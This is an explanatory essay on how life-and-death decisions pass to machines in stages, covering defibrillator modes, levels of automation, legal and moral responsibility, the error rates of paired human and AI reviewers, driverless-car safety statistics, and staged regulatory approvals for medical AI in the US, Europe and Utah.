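# Handing Life-and-Death Decisions to Machines Step by Step, and Who Is Then Responsible

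## What is handed over and what responsibility means

Life-and-death decisions are those on which someone's survival depends, and people usually hand them to machines in stages. Hospitals, carmakers, airlines and armed forces have all done this to some extent. A system often starts by giving advice, then handles routine cases alone, and later acts unless a person objects. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined what happens to the people who stay on to supervise, while philosophers and lawyers have asked who is responsible for a death that no person chose.

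The decision whether to shock a patient's heart shows the stages of handover on a small scale. In ventricular fibrillation the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping, and the patient soon dies unless an electric shock restores the rhythm. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) reports that survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for every minute of delay. But a needless shock is painful and can disturb a healthy rhythm, so a person or a machine has to decide quickly whether the patient needs one.

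### One decision, four arrangements

In the early days of defibrillation, doctors judged the heart rhythm, decided whether to shock and delivered the shock themselves. According to *Milestones in the history of neurocritical care*, Claude Beck achieved the first successful defibrillation during an operation in 1947, with paddles on the exposed heart, and Paul Zoll reported the first through a closed chest in 1956.

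Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a bedside defibrillator that monitors the patient continuously through adhesive electrodes and has two modes. In advisory mode, it detects a dangerous heart rhythm, sounds an alarm, charges itself and prompts the user to deliver the shock. In automatic mode, it delivers the shock without anyone's help, after a delay that staff can set from 10 seconds to 10 minutes. A doctor who reaches the bed in that time can take the electrodes off. The device also keeps monitoring the rhythm during the delay. In one recording, with the delay set to one minute, the patient's racing heartbeat ended on its own after 24 seconds and the device cancelled the shock.

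An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone approving it. A surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore placed the first one in a 57-year-old woman on 4 February 1980. According to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, the early models recognised only ventricular fibrillation, and doctors could not program them. *History of the implantable cardioverter–defibrillator in Germany* recounts that the cardiologist Bernard Lown had opposed the device's development in a 1972 editorial.

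The important difference between the bedside device's two modes is what happens if nobody acts. The device gives no shock in advisory mode but gives one in automatic mode. Decision authority is the power to settle what is done, and a machine has it when its output takes effect without anyone's agreement. Labels do not reliably show whether a machine has this authority. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias reserve "automated" for devices that advise and "automatic" for devices that shock unaided, while other cardiologists call the unaided kind "automated" too. The term "decision support" can be just as loose. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists both a restaurant tip and "target identified and engaged" as outputs of such systems, though engaging a target is already an act.

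A person can also have formal authority over a decision without the knowledge to make it independently. Wurmb, Vollmer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Monitoring of in-hospital cardiac arrest events* that the first person to reach a hospital patient in cardiac arrest is usually a nurse without training in reading heart rhythms. *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* reports that 226 of 236 laypeople in a test managed to deliver a shock with no instruction. These users can choose whether to press the button, but they have no view of their own about the rhythm, so for most purposes the defibrillator's analysis determines whether the patient is shocked.

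A person can notice what the electrodes do not pick up. Ali, Bloom and colleagues (2008), in *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest*, assigned 95 patients at a veterans' hospital near Atlanta to a bedside device in automatic mode, with a 30-second delay. The device shocked a man who was eating an apple. Its trace showed fibrillation, but the ward's own monitor showed a normal rhythm, and anyone in the room could have seen that he was well. The device also delivered a shock to the one patient in its group whose heart went into a sustained dangerous rhythm, 17 seconds after the rhythm met the programmed criteria. The average time to a shock elsewhere in the hospital was 230 seconds. This comparison sets a single event against patients outside the monitored ward; the trial's control group had no arrests, and one of the researchers held a grant from the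 manufacturer. The result illustrates why a hospital might want the automatic mode, but it is far too little evidence to measure the benefit.

### How much of the task the machine does

Engineers have tried to grade such arrangements since the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. The two wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not, as Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains. The scale has ten steps, here in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made standard:

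1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
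10. It settles everything and acts without regard to the person.

The bedside defibrillator is at about step 5 in advisory mode and step 6 in automatic mode. An implant that stores a record for the clinic to read later is near step 8. Authority passes to the machine between steps 5 and 6, where a person's silence begins to count as consent. The other steps are uneven in size. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which matters a good deal for explaining a death but cannot help prevent it. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels, and he writes in his book that they were never meant as design guidance in the original report.

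A single number also hides which part of the task the machine performs. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and allowed each its own degree of automation. For the defibrillator the result looks like this:

| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | Doctor, with a heart trace if there is one | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
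| Device in advisory mode | Device | Device | Device recommends, doctor settles | Doctor presses the button |
| Device in automatic mode, with delay | Device | Device | Device, unless a doctor stops it | Device |
| Implant | Device | Device | Device, under settings a doctor chose | Device |

In advisory mode, the machine does all the monitoring and nearly all the interpreting, but it cannot deliver a shock. Cruise control works the other way around, with the driver choosing the speed and the machine holding it. One can therefore infer little about a system's authority from the label "highly automated" without knowing which function it refers to.

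The car industry nevertheless uses a single scale, on which SAE, the American society of automotive engineers, grades cars from 0 to 5. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gives the 2014 version in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watch. At level 3 the car takes over the safety-critical functions in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take them back. A level 4 car needs no driver in set areas and weather conditions, and a level 5 car needs no driver anywhere.

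Shneiderman objects that ladders of this kind assume more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve a lot of both. The implanted defibrillator partly supports his view. Doctors could not program the 1980 implant at all, whereas later devices do more and also follow rules that a doctor sets for the individual patient. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias compare setting those rules to prescribing a drug. But doctors exercise this control in advance, and Shneiderman accepts that nobody has time to intervene at the moment of the shock. For that reason, he groups implanted defibrillators with airbags and defensive weapons.

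Military and legal writers mostly use a simpler division, based on the person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine. When the person is out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a security example. An image-recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a guard checks the footage, sees no weapon, and takes the error no further. If the same software is built into a weapon that engages whatever it flags, the error may kill someone.

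Wood and Rebera also warn that being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a person can intervene. The person may understand the system poorly, be too slow, or defer to the machine. On a hospital ward, the obstacle is often distance. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias cite median times from collapse to first shock of one minute on monitored wards and five minutes on others. With a 30-second delay like the one in Atlanta, a doctor who is nominally on the loop may well arrive after the shock. The longest setting, ten minutes, would give the doctor enough time to veto the shock, but Ali and colleagues note that resuscitation is ineffective after that long a delay.

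### What "responsible" can mean

When a defibrillator's shock goes wrong, people ask who was responsible, but "responsible" can mean several different things. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The device first correctly classed his rhythm as one that did not call for a shock. Then the lower chambers of his heart stopped beating for a time, and the device mistook faint waves from the upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation and shocked him. Its detection threshold was 0.08 millivolts, lower than that of other defibrillators.

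Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped produce it. The threshold, the man's illness and the act of attaching the electrodes were all causes of this shock. A cause need not be a person, and naming one does not by itself assign blame.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, which exist before anything goes wrong. A defibrillator's manufacturer has to test its threshold, the hospital has to maintain it, and the cardiologist has to choose settings that suit the patient. When a machine takes over some of the work, these duties do not shrink in proportion. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A nurse who watches a ward of self-acting defibrillators has such a job.

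To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of blame or praise. An engineer who set the threshold low after weighing missed arrests against mistaken shocks may deserve no blame for the shock that followed, while one who never looked at the evidence may deserve a great deal. In the Atlanta trial, a patient set off the second mistaken shock on purpose, and so was both a cause of the shock and the person most likely to be to blame for it. On Wood and Rebera's view, the device cannot be responsible, because machines lack the capacity for moral responsibility and, strictly speaking, do not decide anything but "execute processes". This is compatible with decision authority in the sense used above, since a process can settle what happens without having a mind.

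Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment for a harm. Someone can be liable even if nobody blames them. In many countries, for example, the maker of a defective defibrillator owes the injured patient compensation even if it took all reasonable care.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to people who can impose consequences, such as a hospital board, a regulator or a court. Defibrillators make this easier by recording the heart's signal, which allowed Hulleman's group to reconstruct the mistaken shock. But the recording is only evidence. A person or an institution still has to explain the decision, and may do so poorly. Ali and colleagues, for example, state in their abstract that the device monitored patients without inappropriate shocks, but describe two in their results.

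Of these, moral responsibility has the most demanding conditions. Philosophers since Aristotle have generally required both control and knowledge. The control condition is that what happened depended on the person's own choice and that they could have chosen differently. The knowledge condition is that they understood what they were doing and what was likely to follow, or were at fault for not knowing.

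A doctor using paddles ordinarily has both control and knowledge. A nurse who follows an advisory device's prompt has control, since she can choose not to press the button, but knows little about whether the advice is sound. A doctor hurrying to a bed where the 30-second delay before a shock is running out could read the rhythm but may have no control. For an implant, we have to look back to the doctor who chose the settings months earlier. That doctor chose the rule behind the shock, though not the particular shock, and is answerable for it much as a driver who chose to get drunk is answerable for what he later does at the wheel.

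Tracing responsibility back this way works well for the defibrillator because its rule is short. In Atlanta, the rule was to give one shock of fixed strength, after 30 seconds, for a dangerous rhythm faster than 170 beats a minute. A doctor can understand that and predict most of what the device will do. Wood and Rebera argue that with large systems that learn from data, neither users nor developers may be able to see how an input leads to an output, and then even the person who made the earlier choice may have known too little. Some philosophers conclude that certain harms leave a "responsibility gap", in which blame is called for but nobody is an appropriate target. Others look for forms of "meaningful human control" that would keep a person answerable.

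Most machines that now affect who lives and dies are harder to predict than a defibrillator, and their authority has seldom depended on one visible switch. Two questions therefore arise in every field that uses them. What moves decision authority to the machine, when each step looks small and most have a good reason? And where does each kind of responsibility go afterwards?

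## How better performance becomes a reason to hand over decisions

The most common reason for handing life-and-death decisions to a machine is that it makes fewer mistakes than the people who now decide. Suppose doctors miss a deadly condition in 6 of every 100 patients who have it, and a program misses it in 4. A hospital that leaves the decision to its doctors then misses two more of every 100 such patients than it would with the program. Anyone who wants to keep the doctors in charge has to justify those additional missed cases.

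A natural compromise is to let the program propose a decision and have a doctor check it. The two together may do better than either alone, because the doctor should catch some of the program's mistakes, but the doctor can also overrule the program when it is right. A short calculation shows when the harm from these wrong overrides outweighs the benefit of the corrections.

### When a check adds more errors than it removes

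Let m be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After the review, the remaining errors are the machine's uncorrected ones plus the reviewer's new ones:

error rate of the pair = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

Review lowers the error rate only if it corrects more errors, mc, than it introduces, (1 − m)w, which requires m > w/(c + w).

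A reviewer who corrects 25% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs would reduce total errors only if the machine's error rate were above 0.03/0.28, or about 10.7%. A machine with an error rate of 4% makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 100 of them but overrides 288 of the 9,600 correct outputs, so together they make 588 errors, a rate of 5.88%.

| Machine alone | Machine with this reviewer |
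|---|---|
| 20% | 17.4% |
| 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 4% | 5.88% |
| 1% | 3.72% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. Review becomes harmful as the machine improves because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. When the machine's error rate is 4%, review helps only if the reviewer corrects more than 72% of the errors, or wrongly overrides about 1% of the correct outputs instead of 3%.

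The calculation counts all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the errors a reviewer catches are on average three times as harmful as the ones she introduces, review still reduces total harm at an error rate of 4%.

The formula also treats all cases as alike. Suppose the machine's confidence scores identify the hardest tenth of cases, and it errs in 25% of those but only 1.7% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 4%. If the same reviewer checks only the hard tenth, the overall rate falls to 3.6%. So while the formula is a strong argument against checking every case, it is a weaker argument for ending checks altogether.

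### What happens when people and programs decide together

Experiments suggest that real reviewers often fall on the wrong side of the threshold. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports its results in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

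Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when people were better (g = 0.46). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One team in this collection used the same experimental design for several tasks, with a program that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, which was worse than the program alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the program. The program's error rate, m in the formula, was 27% both times, but the threshold was above 27% for the hotel reviews and below it for the birds. Whether a human check is worthwhile therefore depends on who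 is checking what, not only on the machine's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or paid online workers, and the researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory. But the pattern has held with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

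*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative medical experiment on this question. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI program's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The program saw only the image, yet it separated sick from healthy patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did.

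Showing the radiologists the program's predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy, even though the gap between their estimates and the predictions shrank by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the program was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when it was unsure. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the program did not have.

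To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist formed an estimate:

log-odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI's prediction added to what the X-ray had already shown them. The radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

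The two mistakes matter because a perfect combination of radiologist and program would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. Since people did not combine the two well, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case. For cloudy areas in the lung, their best policy gave nearly every case to the program if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If it cost a great deal more, people took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the program's prediction. The experiment therefore supports handing some decisions entirely to the program and leaving others to an unaided doctor.

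In a study by other researchers, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants also held on to their first assessments when the AI was often more accurate, but they gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. Better training might therefore help, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave open.

Hospital records are less controlled evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program for detecting blood clots in the lung (pulmonary embolism). The radiologists agreed with the program in 84% of the cases it flagged and 97% of those it cleared. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but 12% by the second year.

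These figures are not enough to work out c and w, because they do not separate overrides that correct an error from those that create one. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the program's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and program agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. Many of those overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment may also have dissolved the clot, and doctors do not choose patients for a second scan at random. The fall in rejections is just as hard to interpret, because the radiologists may have learned when the program was reliable or may have stopped checking as carefully.

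### Proving that a machine is safer

All of this assumes that someone has measured m. That is very hard to do for driving, because deaths are rare relative to the distance people drive. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They started with the most favourable case, a fleet that never kills anyone. If R is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the number of miles needed to show that reliability with confidence C is

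n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they avoid a fatality on at least 99.9999989% of miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

To show that the cars are actually better than people takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' true rate. The distance needed for 95% confidence, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, is

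n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The distance grows quickly as the two rates approach each other, because the difference between them is squared in the denominator. If the cars are 20% safer than people, they need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same test fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they take less driving to compare:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
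|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little in the 20% example, where the fleet would be involved in about 99 deaths, but it matters more for very safe cars. If cars killed 80% fewer people, the formula would give 177 million miles. The fleet would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance, and the approximation needs about 30 deaths.

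Waiting for proof can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises Kalra and David Groves's modelling of 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and improve to 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

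This is the strongest quantitative case for delegating before a machine is very good. It assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra also warned that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and says he had no influence on the work.

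A policy of releasing cars once they are 10% safer also faces the problem Kalra described a year earlier. By the same formula, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving. That is less than 2% of what Americans drive in a year, but more than any test fleet could cover. The public would therefore have to start using the cars before anyone could know whether they met the condition for release, which is one reason to grant the cars authority in stages.

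Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since supplied some of the evidence. Its peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and takes its human benchmarks from police-reported crashes. According to summaries by Human Progress and eWeek (*Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*), the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

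EVwire reports Waymo's later figures, which cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. They show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 45 fewer by Waymo's count. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 48, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries is strong, but the claim that they prevent deaths is still partly an inference from the injuries. At the 2013 national rate, average drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, and about 9% of the time they would cause none by chance. So even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the usual standard of proof. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

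Critics have also questioned the company's own figures. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, partly addresses this concern. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. But the reduction in all crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes must be reported to the police. Streetsblog's headline also criticizes the bar set by human drivers as "way too low".

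### How the law could make the machine compulsory

Doctors may have to use a machine once the evidence favours it. A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would do in the same circumstances. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that existing malpractice law will require doctors to use diagnostic programs when the programs are demonstrably better than doctors.

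American courts have sometimes found that a whole trade was too slow to adopt new equipment. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court did not accept the excuse that tug owners did not generally provide them. Courts usually defer more to custom in medicine, so they would probably not impose a firm duty to use diagnostic programs until many doctors had adopted them.

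Doctors who are required to consult a program may still overrule it, but the risk of being sued gives them a reason to obey. If a doctor overrides a correct diagnosis and the patient dies, the family's lawyer can show the court that the program was right. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can argue that she met the standard of care. A patient whose life was saved by an override has no reason to sue, so courts never weigh a doctor's good overrides against the bad ones.

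Fear of liability lowers w, which is good, but it is likely to lower c as well. If doctors stop overriding altogether, both fall to zero and the pair's error rate is m. The doctor still signs the diagnosis, but the program now has the authority to decide it, even though no one chose to give it that authority.

Froomkin and his co-authors worry that this outcome will leave medical records consisting mostly of diagnoses made by programs, that developers will train later programs on those diagnoses, and that doctors will be unable to audit the results. They would change the law so that the standard of care requires doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

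Under this proposal, doctors' participation may lead to more deaths in the meantime, if the studies of human–AI pairs are a guide. Its defenders have to argue that being able to notice a program going wrong in ten years is worth some extra errors now. They could well be right, but the value of that ability is much harder to measure than an error rate. The whole argument also depends on a prediction about how judges will apply general principles, and judges may be slower or more deferential to doctors than predicted.

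### What an error rate leaves out

An average can improve while some people fare worse. Suppose doctors err in 6% of cases for every kind of patient, while a program errs in 3% of cases for nine-tenths of patients and 13% for the rest, an average of 4%. Switching to the program would save lives overall but more than double the errors for the remaining tenth.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with algorithms on chest X-rays. For three of the five conditions studied, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms on average, yet at least two radiologists did better on a sizeable minority of patients. If a hospital can identify such patients in advance, it can send them to those radiologists and use the algorithm for everyone else. Otherwise, it has to decide whether fewer errors overall justify worse results for some patients, which it cannot do from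 the error rate alone.

Performance also depends on where people measure it. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates. The results are good evidence about driving on those streets, but much weaker evidence about driving on a mountain road in a snowstorm. Human drivers may do badly there too, so they won't necessarily outperform the cars. But anyone who cites a track record to justify using a machine somewhere new should give a reason to think the conditions are similar.

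Rare catastrophes are the hardest dangers to detect from a safety record, because the record will probably look good whether or not the danger exists. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new kind of crash risk. If an attack on a shared fleet killed 1,000 people and occurred on average once every 10 billion miles, it would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Yet a fleet that had driven 220 million miles would have a 98% chance of never having suffered such an attack. Human drivers make many mistakes, but they do not all make the same one at the same time. Engineers cannot rule out a shared failure by counting past crashes, so they have to examine how the system works.

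Whether a new arrangement looks like an improvement also depends on the baseline people compare it with. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, human–AI pairs performed better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, performed better alone.

Self-driving cars are usually compared with the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the rate would be very roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A car 20% safer than average, at 0.87, would then be more dangerous than a sober driver. The average is still the right comparison for a government that wants fewer deaths, provided the cars replace drunk and sober drivers alike. But a sober person deciding whether to let the car drive has reason to compare it with sober drivers instead.

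The human baseline also varies by place and over time. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so cars that matched Phoenix drivers would look 74% safer if compared with San Francisco drivers. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because people were driving better-designed cars. A driverless car should arguably have to beat a person driving a new car with modern safety equipment, since many buyers would otherwise choose one.

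Finally, measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer, which is not always possible even in medicine. Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most of the diseases in their X-rays, so they counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the pooled judgement of five specialists. When they tried other reasonable definitions, the right answer changed in up to 11% of cases. A difference of two percentage points between doctor and program could therefore disappear under a different definition.

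For some decisions, no test could show, even in principle, whether a program decides better than people do. Doctors who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about whether to continue treating a dying patient, or which of two patients should get the last bed in intensive care. Commanders face a similar problem when they weigh the value of a military target against the harm to civilians nearby. A developer can measure how often a program matches past human decisions, or how closely it follows a formula, but the formula contains someone's judgement about how much each life counts. Until someone has made that judgement, the claim that the program makes fewer errors has no clear meaning.

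## How regulators grant authority in stages

Regulators usually have to decide whether people may use a machine before anyone can prove that it is safe, so they often hand over authority in stages. The machine starts with a narrow task, and a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. If the results meet a set standard, the person reviews decisions afterwards instead, then only a sample of them, and may eventually stop. The regulator can still return to an earlier stage or end the arrangement.

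How much regulators can learn from a stage depends on how many cases it covers. If doctors check 250 of a program's decisions and find no serious mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than about 1.2% of cases. A program that makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 cases has about a 78% chance of making none in 250.

### A program that diagnoses eye disease alone

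In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first program it had allowed to give a screening result without a doctor reading the image. The program, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes. The program then refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

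*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye photography and received four hours of training. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and their grades counted as the right answer.

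In the FDA's analysis of the 819 people with complete results, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. With only 198 affected patients, though, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 82%.

The FDA judged this evidence, but the company paid for the trial and its founder led the published report. The agency limited the program's task instead of requiring a period in which doctors checked each diagnosis. The program was not for people who had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or who had already had certain eye treatments, and it did not look for other eye diseases. The FDA can order a recall if the program proves unsafe, and the company needs a new review before it sells a significantly changed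 version.

The FDA also noted that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the realistic alternative to the program was no examination. But the program's usefulness depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, where 24% of patients had the disease, about a quarter of referrals were false alarms. If only 10% had it, about half of referrals would be false alarms at the same sensitivity and specificity.

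### Reporting only the X-rays that look normal

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, a program that reports on chest X-rays. When it finds with high confidence that an image shows nothing abnormal, it issues the final report without a radiologist looking at the image. All other images go to a radiologist. The only decision ChestLink can make alone is therefore that an X-ray needs no further review.

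Oxipit says it introduces its program at each hospital in three steps. It first runs the program on past X-rays to estimate how many the program could report. The program then drafts reports that radiologists check, and it starts to work alone once they are satisfied with its accuracy. A notified body, a private organisation that European governments designate to certify medical devices, assesses the product, but the hospital and the company decide when supervision can end at a particular site.

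In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested the program on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, whereas the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or 7.8% of all the X-rays.

The program would also have cleared the 10 abnormal images it missed. About one in 13 of the reports it issued alone would therefore have been wrong by the researchers' standard, although very few of the missed abnormalities were critical. To save radiologists more work, a hospital would have to let the program report images it classified with less confidence, which would probably lead it to miss more disease.

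The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and a hospital can send every image back to its radiologists. Sending them back would be easy while the program handles 8% of the work, but harder if the hospital employed fewer radiologists because of the program.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah set out its stages in a contract with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The state signed it in October 2025 under a 2024 law that allows it to waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. Patients prove their identity, photograph the old label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database and either authorises the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

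Doctronic's application relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its program's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent-care visits are weak evidence about prescription renewals, which are mostly for long-term illness. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) therefore requires doctors to review all renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

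The program may not renew controlled substances, such as opioids, or change a dose. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes ADHD drugs and injectables. About 190 drugs remained on the original list, including some that can be dangerous. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause fatal bleeding. Flecainide steadies the heartbeat but can kill people who have had a heart attack.

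A patient may forget to mention such a history, and the agreement does not require the program to see the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to add that requirement and compares the benefits with how little information doctors often have when they renew a prescription.

Doctronic carries the malpractice insurance, which according to Becker's Hospital Review holds the program to the same standard as a doctor. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must cover claims against the state agencies involved. Utah also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals the program authorises, so a prescription may carry the name of a clinician who never looked at the case.

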